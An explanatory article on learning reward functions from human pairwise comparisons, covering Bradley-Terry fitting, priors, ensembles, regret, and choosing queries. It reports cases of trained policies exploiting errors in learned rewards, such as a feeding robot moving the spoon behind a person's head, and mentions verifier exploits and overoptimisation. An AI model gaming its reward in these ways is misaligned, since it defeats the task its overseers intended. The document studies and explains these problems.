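# Recovering a reward function from few human comparisons, and testing whether the trained policy does what the true reward asks

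## The problem and how a known true reward makes it testable

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward function gives the outcome a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to earn higher scores. The reward function is the only description of the task that the training algorithm gets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI developers widely use to train chat assistants, people compare two samples of behaviour and pick the better one. A statistical procedure fits a reward function to their choices, so nobody has to write one by hand, and reinforcement learning then trains the program on the fitted function.

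The fitted function may be wrong, and a program that scores well on a wrong function can do badly at the task people had in mind. This is hard to check with real people because nobody can directly observe a person's reward function, if there is one. Researchers therefore use settings where they chose the correct reward function themselves. They hide it from the learner, let the learner infer what it can from comparisons, and then use the hidden function to score the result.

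### Why not write the reward down, or copy an expert?

Reinforcement learning assumes that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. This is called the reward hypothesis, and Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that it leaves open how to find the signal. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a small game in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's choice in each pair, and could change the weights as often as they liked. Five of them saw only the total reward that their weights gave each clip, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad in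 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a running score of agreement with the expert, and their agents landed in 63% of attempts. Participants changed the weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it. The groups are tiny, and the standard error on the 20% is 20 points, about what one success and four failures would produce. Still, the result suggests that choosing reward weights is hard even for people who use reinforcement learning in their work, and even on a standard exercise like Lunar Lander.

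Asking a language model to write the reward function does not reliably help. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Google's Gemini 3 to write reward functions for several simulators and measured how similarly the written function and the true one ranked 500 simulated runs, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). On an insulin-dosing task, the written function scored 0.16 when the model had no description of the objective and 0.21 when it had a detailed description that another model had written while looking at the true reward's code. On a traffic task, the same kind of description led to a score of 1.00 when the true reward was the average speed of the vehicles, but only 0.17 when the true reward also counted safe distances.

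Learning by copying an expert requires someone who can perform the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled learning from comparisons up to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They gave the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person can recognise a good backflip by such a robot without being able to steer it through one. Similarly, for text, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good sample answers are slow and expensive to write, and that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

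Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch and score, so a fitted function has to score the program's behavior in their place. Christiano and colleagues also found that people were more consistent when they compared clips than when they gave absolute scores, although a comparison only shows which clip a person prefers, not by how much.

### Terms

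*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a small delivery game that illustrates the basic terms. A vehicle moves on a grid. The *state* is everything that matters about the current situation, such as the vehicle's position and the coins still on the map. An *action* is one choice, which in this game is a move. The *reward* is −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the destination, which ends the run. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, so a six-move route that picks up one coin and reaches the destination has a return of −6 + 1 + 50 = 45. Many tasks give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The person compares *segments*,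 which are short stretches of states and actions cut from a run.

Write r for the *true reward*, which the experimenter knows and the learner never sees, and r̂ for the *learned reward*, the function fitted to the comparisons. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π under the true reward. The *regret* of the trained policy π̂ is the true reward lost by using it instead of the best available policy π*:

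regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Suppose the best route earns 45, and the trained policy takes twelve moves, misses the coin and arrives. It earns 38, and its regret is 7. Whether 7 is a lot depends on the task, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescale the result against a policy that moves at random:

score = (J(π̂) − J(random)) / (J(π*) − J(random))

A score of 0 is no better than chance, 1 is optimal, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. If random moves earned −55 on average, the twelve-move policy would score 93/100, or 0.93.

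*Ranking accuracy* is the share of test pairs that r̂ puts in the same order as the true reward or the human label. It evaluates only the learned reward, so it needs no policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use a slightly more general form, in which each test case has one best output and K worse ones, and r̂ gets the case right only if it places the best output above all K. With K = 1, this is the same as accuracy over pairs. They say the measure is popular because it requires only labels, which people can supply, and no direct access to the true reward.

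The setup is simpler for language models, where the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. According to Liu and colleagues, many methods treat each prompt as independent of the others, so the return is just the reward of one response.

### The test loop

1. The experimenter fixes a true reward r.
2. A program or a person compares pairs of segments, and the learner receives only the choices.
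3. A fitting procedure produces a learned reward r̂ from the choices.
4. A training algorithm, or an exact solver, finds a policy that does well on r̂.
5. The experimenter scores that policy on r.

Some experiments go through the loop once. Others return from step 4 to step 2 many times to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest behavior.

The simplest labeller is a script that always prefers the segment with the higher true return. To make the labels more like a person's, experimenters add mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another. Experimenters can also use real people and still know the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the point values of the delivery game and let them drive the vehicle on practice maps before asking which of two paths they preferred. The fitting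 procedure received the preferences but not the point values. This works only if the participants understand the rules, so a survey at the end tested their understanding and attention.

The learner must get its information about r only from the comparisons, but a simulator can also reveal some of it. Robot simulators often end a run when the robot falls over, so the length of the run alone reveals that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks for this reason.

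With the loop in place, an experimenter can ask whether r̂ predicts the labels, whether r̂ matches r, and whether the policy does well on r. The answers sometimes differ, so a yes to one question does not establish a yes to the others.

When a labeller makes mistakes, some labels contradict the true reward. If a script has altered 28% of the labels, the true reward agrees with only 72% of them, and a learned reward that agrees with many more has started to fit the mistakes. A learned reward can also become much more accurate without improving the policy much. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) tests a method of choosing comparisons. In a gridworld, the method cut the difference between learned and true reward by 84% relative to the best competitor, while policy accuracy rose by 5 percentage points. On street maps the figures were 97% and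 1 point. The bonus for reaching the destination was so dominant there that policy accuracy was already about 90% before the first comparison, so most of the improvement in the reward did not affect the policy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats regret and the remaining uncertainty about the reward as separate objectives and measures both. One of its gridworlds has only two starting squares, to test whether a method identifies which parts of the map matter.

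A good policy does not prove that the learned reward is right either. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained policies that behaved well alongside a learned reward, then found that the same reward often failed to train a new policy. The training in step 4 can also fail even when the reward is right, so a bad policy is not proof of a bad reward. How far an experimenter can rule out such a training failure depends on the test bed.

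### Four kinds of test bed

The smallest test bed is a single choice among a finite list of outputs, called a bandit. Shang and colleagues use one input, a list of outputs with known true and learned rewards, and a policy that converts each output's score into a probability. Because the list is finite, they can calculate exactly which way training pushes the policy, whereas real training has to estimate this from samples. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training in which an automatic checker supplies the reward, uses several prompts whose policies share four adjustable numbers, so an update for one prompt affects the others. The experimenters can vary the initial probability of responses that exploit the checker while keeping everything else fixed. A test bed like this can show that a mechanism exists and under what conditions it operates, but not how often large models meet those conditions.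 It also has no sequence of decisions, so errors in crediting an early decision for a later result cannot arise.

A gridworld adds sequential decisions while still allowing most quantities to be computed exactly. On a small map, value iteration finds the best policy for any reward function by updating each state's value from the states reachable from it until the values settle. A poor policy must then come from a poor learned reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of them with a non-zero reward, and reports the true return from planning on the inferred reward as a percentage of the return from planning on the true one. In even smaller worlds, experimenters can rank a policy against all possible policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) added a bonus to three transitions in each of three random worlds,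 and the best policies for the altered rewards landed at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The experimenters chose the transitions to do damage, so the result doesn't show how much harm typical errors cause, but it does show that three wrong entries can be enough to produce a poor policy.

Gridworld results may not carry over to larger problems. When McKinney and colleagues trained the policy for longer between rounds of comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learned reward became less effective for training a new policy. They saw no significant effect of this kind in their small tabular worlds.

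Simulated robots and video games are closer to real applications, and their true reward is a game score or a formula for speed and balance. A script usually does the labelling. For example, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) builds 2,000 labelled pairs from the simulator's own reward. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted labels with human ones. Averaged over seven data sets, policies scored 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. On one data set for a walking robot, however, the score fell from 108.1 with scripted labels to 90.8 with human ones, so scripted labels can be a poor substitute even though the average difference is small. One reason for such gaps is that a simulator's reward can depend on things no viewer can see. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques,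 and Christiano and colleagues dropped that penalty because torques are not visible on video.

Nobody can compute the best policy for these simulators, so the usual benchmark is a policy trained on the true reward. In the 2017 experiments, policies trained from 1,400 scripted comparisons slightly beat that benchmark. Regret is therefore an estimate, and it can come out negative. In the largest simulators, training even one policy takes a lot of computation. For the insulin task, which runs for 5,760 steps, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't train a policy and instead compare how the learned and true rewards rank recorded runs. They chose this comparison because it tests the learned reward on all runs, not only the best ones. However, training pushes a policy toward the runs that the learned reward ranks highest, so an error in ranking those runs can do more harm than its share of the average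 suggests.

No simulator can compute the true reward for open-ended text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead used a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the one it scored higher, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. Researchers could then watch for overoptimisation, the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the rationale, which is that a small model imitating a large one is a scaled-down version of a large model imitating people. Farias (2026) still uses this set-up in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, but with bigger models. There, a gold model of 70 billion parameters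 labels data for learned rewards of 0.6 to 4 billion.

The weakness is that the gold model is itself a fitted function. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of stories ranked by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but they warn that this agreement, measured on human stories, does not establish that the judge is reliable on what a policy writes later in training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, took more precautions. They averaged two gold models built on different base models, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 test pairs, and had two judges from an unrelated model family check the result. The judges agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs. Experiments of this kind show how realistic policies perform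 against a fixed standard, but not whether people would like the outputs. Exact regret also cannot be computed, because nobody can search every possible response for the best one.

### A four-output example

A one-step choice is small enough to write out in full. Suppose that a prompt has four possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
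| a | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| d | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The learned reward contains a single error, and it is on d, the rarest output.

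## Fitting a reward function to pairwise comparisons

The four-output example assumed a set of learned scores. In practice, a fitting procedure has to infer them from a list of choices, and most procedures use the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952.

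### Scores, segments and the loss

The model gives each item a score and assumes that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i over j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between two scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. When people compare segments, the score of a segment is its return. In the delivery game, each move has a reward of −1 and a coin has a reward of 1, so a three-move segment with a coin has a return of −2 and one without has a return of −3. The model predicts that a person picks the segment with the coin 73% of the time. If that segment contained the destination, worth 50, instead of the coin, the person would almost certainly pick it. Christiano and colleagues did not discount within a segment, which amounts to assuming that people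 do not care when something happens in it.

Adding 10 to every score changes no gap, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy on it. (With segments of unequal length, a constant added to every step does matter, because it favours the longer segment.)

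To fit the reward, a training algorithm looks for the r̂ with the smallest cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ ln σ(R̂(preferred) − R̂(rejected))

R̂ is the learned reward r̂ summed over a segment, and the loss is summed over all comparisons. The r̂ that minimizes the loss also makes the observed choices most probable, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Each training update raises the score of the preferred segment and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. A pair that the model gets wrong with 95% confidence changes the gap between the scores nineteen times as much as a pair that it gets right with 95% confidence. Within a segment, the update adjusts the reward for every time step equally, whether or not that step was the reason for the choice. Training can separate the rewards of these steps only if the steps also occur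 in other segments, in different combinations.

### A worked example

Suppose that A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and nobody compares A with C. If all scores start equal, the model gives every outcome a 50% chance. Each of A's three wins over B then pushes the gap between their scores up by 0.5, and its one loss pushes the gap down by 0.5, so the gap grows. It stops growing at ln 3, about 1.10, where the predicted chance that A beats B is 3/4 and three upward pushes of 0.25 balance one downward push of 0.75. The gap between B and C is the same, so A scores 2 ln 3 above C, and the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time.

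The 90% depends on a single scale of scores explaining all the choices. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores would reproduce the preferences if the three items formed a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Checking whether people's choices follow the model is a separate problem from fitting it.

If A beats B in all 4 comparisons, widening the reward gap between them always lowers the loss, so the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite. The loss is 0.027 at a gap of 5 and 0.0002 at a gap of 10. Ford proved in 1957 that, in general, a finite best fit exists only if every way of dividing the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other.

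Sparse data often break this condition. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first output with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model has a 0.27 probability of picking the third output in that one comparison. If that happens, the fit places the third output infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on the fit chooses the third output, whose true reward is 0. The other 1,000 comparisons do not help because none of them involves the third output.

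Error-free labels cause the same problem. If a script always labels the item with the higher return as preferred, the best item never loses. When r̂ ranks all the training pairs correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further, so the size of the fitted rewards depends on when training stops. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats the model as a special case of logistic regression, for which statisticians had already worked out when estimates become infinite.

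### Priors and posteriors

The usual remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes which gaps are plausible before any comparison. A standard normal prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it adds g²/2 to the loss for a gap of g. With 4 wins out of 4, the best gap then solves

4 / (1 + e^g) = g

The solution is about 1.04, and the model predicts that A beats B 74% of the time. The same prior shrinks gaps that would be finite without it. With 3 wins out of 4, the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.51, and if both gaps in the chain have this prior, the prediction for A against C falls from 90% to 73%. The effect is weaker with more data, and with 30 wins out of 40 the gap is 0.97. In machine learning, a penalty on the square of a quantity is called ridge or ℓ2 regularisation, and it is equivalent to a normal prior.

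With so few comparisons, the choice of prior matters a lot. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, prefers a logistic prior on each score because it makes every probability of beating an average opponent equally likely before any data are seen. This has the same effect as adding two fictitious games for each item against an average opponent, one won and one lost. For A's 4 wins out of 4, this prior gives a gap of about 2.02 and a prediction of 88% instead of 74%. Four comparisons are too few to show which prediction is closer to the truth. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, compared proposed priors against four requirements, including that swapping two teams or removing one should not affect the prior for the rest. Normal and generalised logistic priors on the scores both met all four, so these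 requirements do not decide between them either.

The gap of 1.04 is only the peak of the posterior, the distribution over gaps that results from combining the prior with the data. Under the full posterior, there is still a 7% probability that B is the better item, even though A won every time. This information is useful for deciding which pair to ask about next, but a point estimate discards it. However, Bayesian fits usually need repeated random sampling, which Newman considers too slow to compete with a point estimate, and an exact posterior is infeasible to compute for a large neural network.

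### Tables, linear functions, trees and networks

So far every item has had its own score, as in a table. A table can represent any reward function over a finite set of states, and it is easy to read. But it can't estimate the reward of a state that no comparison covered, so it suits small gridworlds and bandits.

A linear reward function scores an item by a weighted sum of its features, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ and so on, so it can score items that nobody has compared. In the delivery game, the features could be the number of moves, the number of coins and whether the vehicle has arrived, which leaves three weights to find. Liu and colleagues show that the fit becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. This regression has no false optima where the training algorithm could get stuck. Because it uses only differences, no number of comparisons will determine the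 weight on moves if the two segments in every pair have the same number of moves. The larger weakness is that somebody has to pick the features. For instance, a weight on altitude can't express that flying below 50 is dangerous and that any height above it is fine.

A decision tree can express such a threshold. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, fit one in four stages:

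1. Estimate a return for each whole run from the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Give each leaf of the tree a reward, which is the average return per step of the runs that pass through it, weighted by how long each run spends there.
3. Add rules of the form "altitude below 50", each time choosing the rule that most reduces the number of pairs the tree puts in the wrong order.
4. Remove rules again, keeping the version with the fewest wrong pairs plus a charge for every leaf.

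They tested the method on three simulated flying tasks with 1,000 scripted comparisons per run, and measured regret on a scale where 0 matches an agent given the true reward and 1 matches a random agent. Median regret on the three tasks was 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for neural networks, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 for trees, and 0.28, 0.13 and 0.06 for trees that used an older rule for choosing splits. The trees performed worse than the networks, though not by much on two of the tasks, but their mistakes are much easier to find. For example, the best tree for a pursuit task had 17 leaves and contained the correct altitude limit of 50, but it missed the true reward's preference for a distance of 20 from the other aircraft. The smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3.

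Neural networks are the dominant choice for video games and language because they don't require hand-picked features. For language models, the reward function is usually a pretrained network with its output layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. This new layer is again a linear function, but its inputs are features the network has learned (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model).

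Pretraining can make a large difference when comparisons are few. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) fits rewards for an agent that has to go to one of two jump pads. With 100 comparisons, a reward model built on the agent's own trained encoder, the part of the network that processes what the agent observes, reached about 90% accuracy on test data. With a random encoder, results varied widely, and accuracy for the right-hand pad fell to about 20% as more data was added. This is probably because 84% of the successful runs to that pad started from the same point, and the reward model had learned to give higher rewards to short runs from there.

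Training also corrects a network more on some pairs than on others. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends on the probability given to the wrong choice and on the distance between the two responses' feature vectors. Two nearly identical pieces of code, one of which contains a fatal bug, have feature vectors that are close together, so the pair produces only a weak correction even when the model ranks it wrongly. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest updates. In some experiments with language models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, dividing each pair's loss by its distance raised results on the reasoning category by more than 5%.

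All of this assumes that the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Best-of-n keeps only the top-scoring output, so the order is enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore proposes using an ordinary binary classifier in place of the Bradley-Terry loss. Policy gradient training also uses the size of the scores, so a badly scaled reward can harm it more.

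### Ties and random answers

When people can't choose between two items, the simplest treatment is to count the tie as half a win for each. If A wins three comparisons and ties the fourth, it has 3.5 wins out of 4 and the gap is ln 7, about 1.95, so one tie is enough to keep the gap finite. Christiano and colleagues did this when people called two clips equally good, and dropped the pair when people said they could not compare the clips. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, also describes training labels of 0.5 for its most reliable tied pairs, and 0.999, rather than 1, for its most reliable clear preferences. The 0.999 label also keeps the gap finite, since the loss is smallest at a gap of about 6.9.

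A model can instead treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. In the version Newman uses, which Davidson proposed in 1970, a parameter ν sets how common ties are. Two equally good items tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), or one time in three if ν is 0.5, and ties become rarer as the gap between the items widens. This makes better use of the data if ties mean that two items are close.

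Half-wins can also record a split vote among several people, but the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between rewards. Two responses that divide people therefore look the same as two that nobody can tell apart. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), Fang, Han and colleagues give each response a variance as well as a mean. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every predicted choice unchanged. They solve this by adding two coarse labels, one for whether a response is above a low quality threshold and one for whether it is above a high one.

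A different problem is the careless answer. Under the plain model, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks to almost nothing as the gap grows, but a tired person can press the wrong button on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

P(i over j) = 0.9 × σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + 0.05

The predicted chance can now never exceed 95%, so one absurd label has a limited effect on the fit. If A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, the fitted gap rises from 1.10 to 1.25, because carelessness now explains part of A's one loss. A prior is still needed, because the best-fitting gap is still infinite when A wins 4 of 4. It is now also infinite when A wins 19 of 20, because random answers fully account for the single loss.

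### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models fitted to slightly different data. Where the models disagree, the data probably do not determine the reward, so an ensemble gives a rough idea of the uncertainty without a full posterior. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three networks, each on a sample of the comparisons drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. On average, such a sample leaves out about 37% (1/e) of the comparisons, which is also the share they held out to check each network.

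They normalised each network's rewards separately before averaging them. Suppose one network scores three segments 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 20, 10 and 0. The raw averages are 10, 5.5 and 1, which follow the second network's order only because its numbers are larger. After normalisation the two sets of scores are exact opposites and cancel out, so the ensemble correctly ranks no segment above another. Averaging also hides the disagreement between networks, so anyone who wants to use that disagreement has to keep the separate scores.

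### What held-out pairs show

A reward model is over-fitting when its loss keeps falling on the training pairs but rises on held-out pairs. The loss can also reveal overconfidence that ranking accuracy misses. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time. On new comparisons of this pair, a model that predicts 75% has an average loss of 0.56, and one that predicts 99% has an average loss of 1.16. Both models rank A first, so their accuracy is the same.

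Large reward models overfit quickly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that accuracy on training and held-out pairs rose together during the first pass through a set of human preferences. In later passes, training accuracy kept rising while held-out accuracy stopped improving and then fell. *Command A* (2025) describes the same problem and calls the drop on a second pass a catastrophic collapse. Its reward model is therefore trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then on about 350,000 better ones at a lower learning rate.

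Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping training early helps. If each output has its own score and all scores start equal, the first training step changes each score in proportion to that output's wins minus its losses. In their three-output case, the first output has about 460 more wins than losses and the third has at most one more, so a single unlucky comparison can't rank the third first. They also propose moving each label slightly towards the model's own prediction after every pass. A rare pair's label then approaches 50% before the gap between the two scores grows large, while common pairs keep their labels long enough to be fitted. When a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, the standard method's held-out loss began to rise after one or two passes, while the loss with their method kept falling.

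Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of the ℓ2 penalty to keep the loss on held-out pairs between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

All these checks use pairs from the same source as the training data, so they can't detect an error on behaviour that rarely occurs there. In the four-output example, suppose an experimenter draws test pairs from the starting policy and discards pairs of identical outputs. Output d, the worst of the four, appears in about 3% of the remaining pairs. The learned reward orders the other 97% correctly but ranks d first.

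Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this pattern in three simulated robot tasks, with more than 52,000 scripted comparisons for each:

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
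| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Accuracy was about the same on the training pairs as on the held-out ones, so this was not over-fitting. Policy training had not failed either, since the learned reward scored the policies trained on it higher than the successful ones. In the feeding task, the learned reward relied on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other, instead of the absolute distance. The two mostly agree on the recorded runs, because the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front. During training, however, the policy learned to score even higher by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

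Small differences in held-out loss are also a poor guide to which reward models will be overoptimised. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares several 44-million-parameter reward models whose held-out losses differed only slightly. The one with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation when used to select outputs, while others with lower losses did.

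## How many comparisons are needed and which to ask for

The fitting procedures described so far start from a finished list of comparisons. Someone first has to decide how many comparisons to collect and which pairs to ask about.

### What one answer is worth

Suppose that the only unknown in the delivery game is the value of a coin, which lies somewhere between 0 and 8, and that each move costs 1. The first question offers a detour of four extra moves that picks up a coin. A person who takes the detour values the coin at more than 4, so the next question makes the detour six moves long. Each error-free answer halves the remaining range, and ten answers leave 1/1024 of it, or about 0.008. (Detours with several coins can test fractions. Two coins for eleven extra moves test whether a coin is worth more than 5.5.)

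This works only with well-chosen questions. If each question tested a random value from the full range, ten answers would leave a sixth of the range still possible on average, and it would take about 2,000 answers to narrow it as far as ten well-chosen questions do.

An answer that halves the possibilities carries one bit of information, the most that a choice between two options can carry. Mistakes reduce this amount. If the person is right with probability p, an answer carries

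1 − H(p) bits, with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the answer, which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when it is a coin toss. Locating the coin's value to within 1/1024 of its range takes ten bits, so the minimum number of comparisons rises quickly with the error rate:

| Share of right answers | Bits per answer | Comparisons for ten bits, at least about |
| --- | --- | --- |
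| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 344 |

The table assumes that all questions are equally hard. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they get harder as the search narrows, because the two options become nearly equal in reward. If a question tests a value 0.1 away from the coin's true value, the reward gap between the two routes is also 0.1, so the person is right 52.5% of the time and the answer gives only 0.002 bits of information. Offering ten coins for ten times the detour would raise the gap to 1 and the information to 0.16 bits, if people judge ten coins as consistently as one. So a good question is one that the person can answer reliably but whose answer the experimenter can't predict.

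A reward function with fifteen weights needs 150 bits for the same precision on each weight. With that many unknowns, choosing the questions also helps less at first. If the experimenter knows nothing about the signs and relative sizes of the weights, the first answer is equally likely to go either way for any pair. With error-free labels, a random pair then carries a full bit, and no other pair can do better. Selection starts to matter once earlier answers have made some of the later ones predictable. (For a neural network, nobody can do this sum by counting parameters, because many settings of the parameters produce the same rewards.)

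### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues showed that hundreds or thousands of answers can be enough to train policies for simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and for Atari games. Their system ran the steps of the test loop in parallel, so the policy kept training while new answers changed the learned reward. Questions showed two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rate of new questions fell as training went on. This gave the policy a usable reward early and left some questions for situations it reached only later.

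The labeller was either an error-free script or a contractor who had read a short description of the task. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair.

Episode endings leaked information about the task, so on the robot tasks the researchers replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons. Atari games display the score, so the researchers covered that part of the screen in black. They also covered the speedometer in the racing game Enduro and the count of enemy ships in the shooting game BeamRider, and withheld the signal that a life or a game had ended.

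One study compared policies trained on eight robot tasks from 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels, and from 700 human ones, with policies trained on the true reward. With 700 scripted labels, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward on every task, though training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better, possibly because the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually precedes a high reward, which makes it easier to learn from. On most tasks, a human label was worth between half and one scripted label. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did clearly better than scripted ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot, which helped training. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the tasks.

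The seven Atari games were harder, and contractors gave 5,500 labels for each. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels matched or came close to training on the true score. (The paper discusses results for 3,300 scripted labels but lists budgets of only 350, 700 and 1,400.) On Space Invaders and Breakout, policies trained on scripted labels improved a lot but never reached that level. A set of human labels often did about as well as a scripted set 40% smaller. With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, human labels beat training on the true score. A policy that explores at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

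At the time, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for one game cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels would soon bring diminishing returns.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using scripted labels (700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game). The rule for choosing pairs, which favoured those on which the three reward networks disagreed, did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

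The researchers tried replacing clips with single frames only on the robots, where they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. A longer clip helped more than a shorter one, but less per frame. People took a while to understand even very short clips, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to the length of the clip.

Training did badly when all the labels were collected at the start, because the early policy's behaviour covers only part of what a later policy does. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. These experiments supported collecting comparisons throughout training more clearly than they supported any rule for choosing them.

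A last test replaced comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though exact totals should be more informative. This is probably because rewards vary so widely in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

### Disagreement, volume removal and information gain

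The disagreement rule belongs to a family of rules that score a candidate pair using several guesses about the reward, such as the members of an ensemble or samples from a posterior. Suppose there are two equally likely guesses, and each gives a probability that the person will prefer the first segment of a pair. Three rules would score four pairs as follows:

| Pair | Guess 1 | Guess 2 | Disagreement (variance) | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
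| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

In the 2017 experiments, ensemble disagreement was the variance among three networks' predictions of the human's answer. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it would show the human and kept those with the highest variance. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be.

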